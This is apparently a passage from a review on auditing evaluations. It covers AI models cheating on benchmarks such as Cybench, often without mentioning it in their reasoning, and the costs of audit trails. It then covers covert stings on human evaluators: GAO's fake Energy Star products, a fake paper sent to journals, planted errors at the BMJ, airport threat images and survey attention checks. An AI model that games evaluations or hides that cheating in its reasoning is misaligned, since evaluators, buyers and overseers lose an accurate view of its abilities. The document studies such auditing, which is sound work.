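A model's own reasoning only sometimes helps an auditor detect cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification, so an auditor relying on these statements would have missed the rest. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI therefore treats its automatic monitor's figures as a lower bound.

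### Publishing an audit with every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what they did about leaks, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would publish a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

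Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the reports of the seven developers in their study. Four of the developers evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In the Dreadnode runs without a ban, the same model passed 20 of 23 challenges, and 5 of those passes showed signs of cheating.

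The case for the rule is that readers cannot detect the problem from a pass rate alone, and the people who run the evaluation already have most of the evidence. A buyer who knew that a third of the passes on a benchmark involved looking up the answer would interpret the score very differently. Publishing the verdict on each task would also let other researchers find the auditor's mistakes.

The main objection to these audits is how much work they take. The Dreadnode transcripts contained about 168,000 messages, and a person reading one every ten seconds would need about 470 hours. In OpenAI's review of 138 problems, engineers made at least 828 separate assessments. Checking stability requires running every task several times. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and it warns that the extra work delays results at a time when developers are releasing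 models quickly.

Publishing everything could also damage the benchmark. Transcripts contain answers, and developers could use a list of unstated requirements as a training target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but outsiders then have to trust its verdicts. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the audit's methods, error rates and totals, and let independent reviewers examine the transcripts in confidence.

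Even a small audit can be useful. If a careful reader examines 59 randomly chosen passes and finds no cheating, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all passes involved cheating. This assumes that the reader never misses a cheat. If the reader catches only half of them, the limit rises to about 10%, so even a small audit should report how often its reader caught cheating in transcripts known to contain it.

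## Covert tests of human evaluators

Institutions tested human evaluators with fake and flawed submissions long before anyone used an AI judge. Most of these tests were covert because evaluators may look harder when they know somebody is checking them, but secrecy also means deceiving them.

### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than similar models. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The GAO then used them to seek the label for 20 products that did not exist.

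GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected 2 and had not responded on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered clock radio the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster attached.

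The programme mostly checked whether the manufacturer's own figures met its criteria, rather than measuring efficiency, and GAO submitted figures that did. The clock went through an online system that alerted staff only to unusual figures. Officials from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, said that probably nobody had read the clock's description. Staff did question the figures for a dehumidifier, which looked too good at 20% better than the best similar product, and asked the company to confirm them. The company confirmed them by email, without evidence, and got the label.

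| Evidence required | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's word only | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification by an independent body | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Fourteen approvals and no rejections would give an upper bound on specificity of about 19%, using the formula for known-bad items. But these products all relied on the same weakness, and GAO did not choose them at random, so the bound is weak evidence about other kinds of bad application.

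Both rejections relied on outside evidence. Officials found that a trade institute had never tested the ventilating fan, although the application said it had, and the light bulb lacked results from an accredited laboratory. Such a requirement works only if somebody enforces it. On the air cleaner's form, GAO left the field for a safety laboratory's file number blank. Staff asked whether the product met the standard and accepted an email saying that it did.

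According to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, an agency official replied that the certificates posed no problem for consumers because the products did not exist. That is a poor defence, since a real manufacturer could have submitted the same false figures. Officials argued more convincingly that the programme also tested some products after they reached the shops and that competitors reported each other's false claims. GAO did not test these later checks, so its investigation does not show how many labelled products wasted energy. Officials also hoped that the threat of prosecution would deter false claims, but the application forms cited the wrong part of US law.

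The agencies then moved towards independent testing before approval. The EPA had published its plan in December 2009, three months before GAO reported, although Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, presents the change as a response to the investigation. The EPA's inspector general had found in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification worked, so the problem was already known, though the fake products may have added urgency.

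### One bad paper and 304 journals

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a scientific journal's editor decides whether to publish it. In 2013, the journalist John Bohannon tested peer review at open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors for each paper they publish. According to *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* in *Science*, he wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of one paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells.

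The paper claimed that higher doses had stronger effects, but its graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells, unlike the untreated ones, had also received a large amount of alcohol, which kills cells. Biologists at Harvard helped Bohannon make the faults obvious but dull, because the data in early drafts were so odd that they looked like a possible discovery.

Bohannon sent the paper to one journal from each of 304 publishers. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 (62%) accepted it and 98 rejected it. The other 49 seemed abandoned or had not decided. About 60% of the decisions showed no sign of peer review. Reviewers noticed a scientific problem in only 36 of the submissions, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. These 16 would have counted as successes in a test of the reviewers alone.

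The most common objection, raised in Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), was that Bohannon had no comparison group of subscription journals. His results therefore cannot show that open access leads to worse reviewing. David Roos, a biologist whose complaint had prompted the investigation, strongly suspected that subscription journals would have done no better. Charging authors on acceptance gives a journal a motive to accept bad papers, but without the comparison nobody can tell how much that motive mattered.

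A comment under The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) quotes Bohannon's reason for leaving out subscription journals, which was that they usually take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year. That is a reasonable excuse for not measuring a small difference between subscription and open-access journals, but a modest comparison group could have shown whether the difference was large. If subscription journals would have accepted the paper half the time, he would have needed about 270 decisions from them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they would have accepted it only 30% of the time, he would have needed about 20.

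The 62% acceptance rate is also a poor estimate for open-access journals as a whole. Bohannon drew 137 of the 304 publishers from a librarian's list of suspected "predatory" publishers, and 82% of those that reached a decision accepted the paper. Among publishers in a directory of supposedly credible journals, the rate was 45%. The overall figure depends on how many publishers came from each list. It also counts a publisher with one journal the same as one with hundreds.

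Another commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's article checked which of the journals appeared in Web of Science, a selective index. Only 3 of the 39 indexed journals that reached a decision had accepted the paper, compared with 154 of the other 216. So acceptance rates differed greatly among open-access journals, although the sting could not compare open-access journals with any others.

Rejecting one terrible paper does not show that a publisher was falsely accused, so The Scholarly Kitchen goes too far when it concludes from the 82% that the list falsely accused nearly one publisher in five.

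### Errors planted in good manuscripts

Journals have also tested their own reviewers. In a trial published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the medical journal *BMJ* inserted eight errors into a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to about 400 reviewers. Martyn (2011), one of her co-authors, retells the trial in *Peer review* as a conversation between an editor and Socrates. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. In a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which William Baxt and colleagues also published in 1998, reviewers missed most of the planted errors too.

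Counting errors found can make reviewers look worse than they are. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ* reviewers described telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to supply more. An editor who received that review would have made the right decision, but the reviewer could score at most three out of eight.

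A larger *BMJ* trial recorded both the errors reviewers found and their verdicts. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received self-teaching materials, and a third had no training. The results for the later papers come from *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004).

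| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Recommended rejecting second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

The untrained reviewers found less than a quarter of the major errors in the second paper, yet three quarters of them recommended rejecting it. They were much better at recognising a bad paper than at listing its errors. An editor choosing papers mainly needs the recommendation, while authors need to know the errors so they can correct them.

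Trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, about six months later, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for earlier performance. The trained groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second, but so did the untrained group, perhaps through practice or because the errors were easier to find. Without the untrained group for comparison, the editors might have concluded that the benefit of training was growing.

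The higher rejection rates are harder to interpret because every paper in the trial was bad, so the researchers could not measure how often trained reviewers would reject a good one. Training may have made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad, or only harsher. Since trained reviewers also found more real errors at first, harshness probably isn't the whole explanation.

These reviewers had volunteered and knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful or less careful. Some searched for the papers, found the published originals and looked harder for errors, while others assumed that published work was sound. Fewer than half of the reviewers the journal considered took part, and those who dropped out after one paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. So the journal's typical reviewer may have been worse at finding errors than the averages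 suggest.

Other attempts to improve reviewing have also had little success. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback involving 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials varied so much that a modest benefit remains possible.

### Rare threats and planted ones

Airports continuously test their X-ray screeners using threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then gives the screener feedback. Under European rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

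The images serve a second purpose because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in laboratory searches in 2005. WBUR (2011) gives an example based on Wolfe's experiments. When 20 bags containing weapons are mixed with 20 harmless ones, a typical person misses about 4 of the weapons, compared with 8 or 9 when the same 20 bags are among 1,000.

The effect also occurs among experts. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, which *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises, specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The researchers had chosen the cases for the study, so the 30% does not measure the clinic's overall performance, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*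 cautions. The comparison is still sound because the cancers were the same in both settings.

When targets are rare, people end their searches sooner and need more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that the misses are easy to prevent if people can correct a hasty response. That may explain some laboratory results, where participants press a key as fast as they can. It cannot be the full explanation, because eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and being able to correct a response does not help someone who never looked at the target.

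Planted threats could counteract this effect. If a machine adds one to every fiftieth bag, the screener sees a threat in at least 2% of bags, however rare real ones are. Since the screener does not know which threats are real, any extra vigilance should also help catch the real ones. Laboratory evidence offers some support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms, so part of the gain came from a greater willingness to report a threat.

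This double purpose complicates the measurement, because adding threats may itself make screeners more vigilant. An airport that switched the system off could not assume that the detection rate would stay the same.

The planted threats also have to look real. At one European airport, screeners had detected 88% of the projected threat images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600, and the ratings implied that 34% of all the projected images had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught all the unrealistic images, they would have caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Of the images added to loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with 8% of those added to bags, so an airport could improve the test considerably by changing where the threats appear.

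Planting threats more often may not help screeners catch every kind of threat. Players of a baggage-search game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that a screener who sees many planted guns could still overlook an unusual bomb. The same probably applies to people who review an AI system's work, and repeatedly planting the same simple bug might teach them to find only that bug.

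Airports also use covert tests in which people carry forbidden items through a checkpoint. These test the whole procedure, including passenger searches, and the results can be much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. In 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, called the results of its checkpoint tests "disappointing and troubling". Its testers were auditors with no special training. The figures are classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with detection rates for projected images.

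Even official covert tests can overstate how well screeners perform. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the agency responsible for US airport screening found one of its covert testing programmes unreliable, with pass rates that were probably too high, and hired a contractor to run independent tests. The agency's data on projected images were also incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. After analysing several months of newer data, it decided that the images were useful for keeping screeners alert but not for designing their training.

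### Questions with known answers

Companies that pay many people to label data often mix in questions whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many wrong. Survey researchers similarly use attention checks, such as an item that tells the respondent to choose "strongly disagree". Someone who clicks at random among five options has a 1 in 5 chance of passing one such check, but only a 1 in 625 chance of passing four.

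In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI respondent could pass almost all survey attention checks. The checks still distinguish attentive people from careless ones, as their designers intended. But researchers had also come to treat a pass as a sign that a response was a person's genuine opinion, which was reasonable when carelessness was the main threat. An AI system can follow a check's instruction without having the opinion that the survey is supposed to measure.

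Adding more checks can make this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 responses come from 850 attentive people, 100 careless ones and 50 AI respondents. Attentive people pass each check 98% of the time, and the AI respondents always pass. Four checks remove nearly all the careless responses, which makes the dataset look cleaner, but they also remove about 66 attentive ones, so the AI share rises from 5% to 6%. With ten checks, it rises to 6.7%.

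Known-answer questions lose value when the labels are supposed to provide an independent human check on an AI judge, because a worker who secretly asks a language model for the answers may pass every known-answer question and still share the judge's errors on the difficult items. The questions keep more of their value when the aim is only to collect correct labels, since a correct label is useful whoever supplies it.

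### From a sting to a rate

One false pass proves that an evaluator can approve bad work. Estimating how often this happens requires a random sample of the evaluators testers want to describe, and finding out what causes it requires a comparison group. Testers also have to submit both good and bad work to learn whether an evaluator can tell them apart.

| Test | Choice of evaluators | Comparison | Good work included |
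|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star | One programme | None | No |
| Lichen paper | One journal per publisher, from two lists | No subscription journals | No |
| *BMJ* training trial | Volunteers from one journal's reviewers | Random assignment to training or no training | No |
| Threat images | Screeners at airports that use the system | Between screeners | Yes, ordinary bags |

Suppose Bohannon had included subscription journals and had sent a sound version of the paper to half of the journals in each group. The open-access journals might have accepted 65% of the sound papers and 60% of the flawed ones, and the subscription journals 25% and 20%. On flawed papers alone, the subscription journals would look much better, but only because they rejected more papers of both kinds. Youden's index would be 0.05 for both groups, so neither would be much good at telling sound papers from flawed ones.

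Good items can be easy to obtain. Godlee and colleagues started with a real paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, so they could have sent the original to some reviewers and the damaged version to others. Mutation testing uses the same pairing.

### Deceiving the people under test

Covert tests take up people's time without their consent and can embarrass them. When the *BMJ* told its reviewers what it had done in the 1998 trial, some felt tricked and wrote angry letters, according to Martyn. In the later training trial, the researchers obtained consent and the approval of an ethics committee, but this meant the reviewers knew which papers were tests.

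Bohannon limited the harm by withdrawing each accepted paper, telling the journal that the authors had found a serious flaw. Few reviewers spent much time on the science, partly because so few journals reviewed the paper. Malcolm Lader, who edited one of the journals that accepted it, objected that the sting damaged trust in research from disadvantaged countries. Bohannon had invented African authors and institutions because he hoped that editors would be less suspicious if they found no trace of them online. Lader's objection does not excuse accepting the paper, but the sting could bring more suspicion on real researchers at little-known African institutions.

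GAO followed the professional standards for government investigators, withdrew the three products still awaiting a decision and briefed both agencies on its findings. But real companies contacted two of its fake manufacturers to buy products, so the deception also reached people GAO had not meant to test.

Threat images avoid much of this conflict because screeners know that the machine will sometimes add one, but not when. A journal or company could do the same by telling new reviewers that some of their work will be a test, and by revealing each planted item as soon as they have judged it. Reviewers might take more care because they expect tests, but as long as the tests continue, the real work also benefits from that care.
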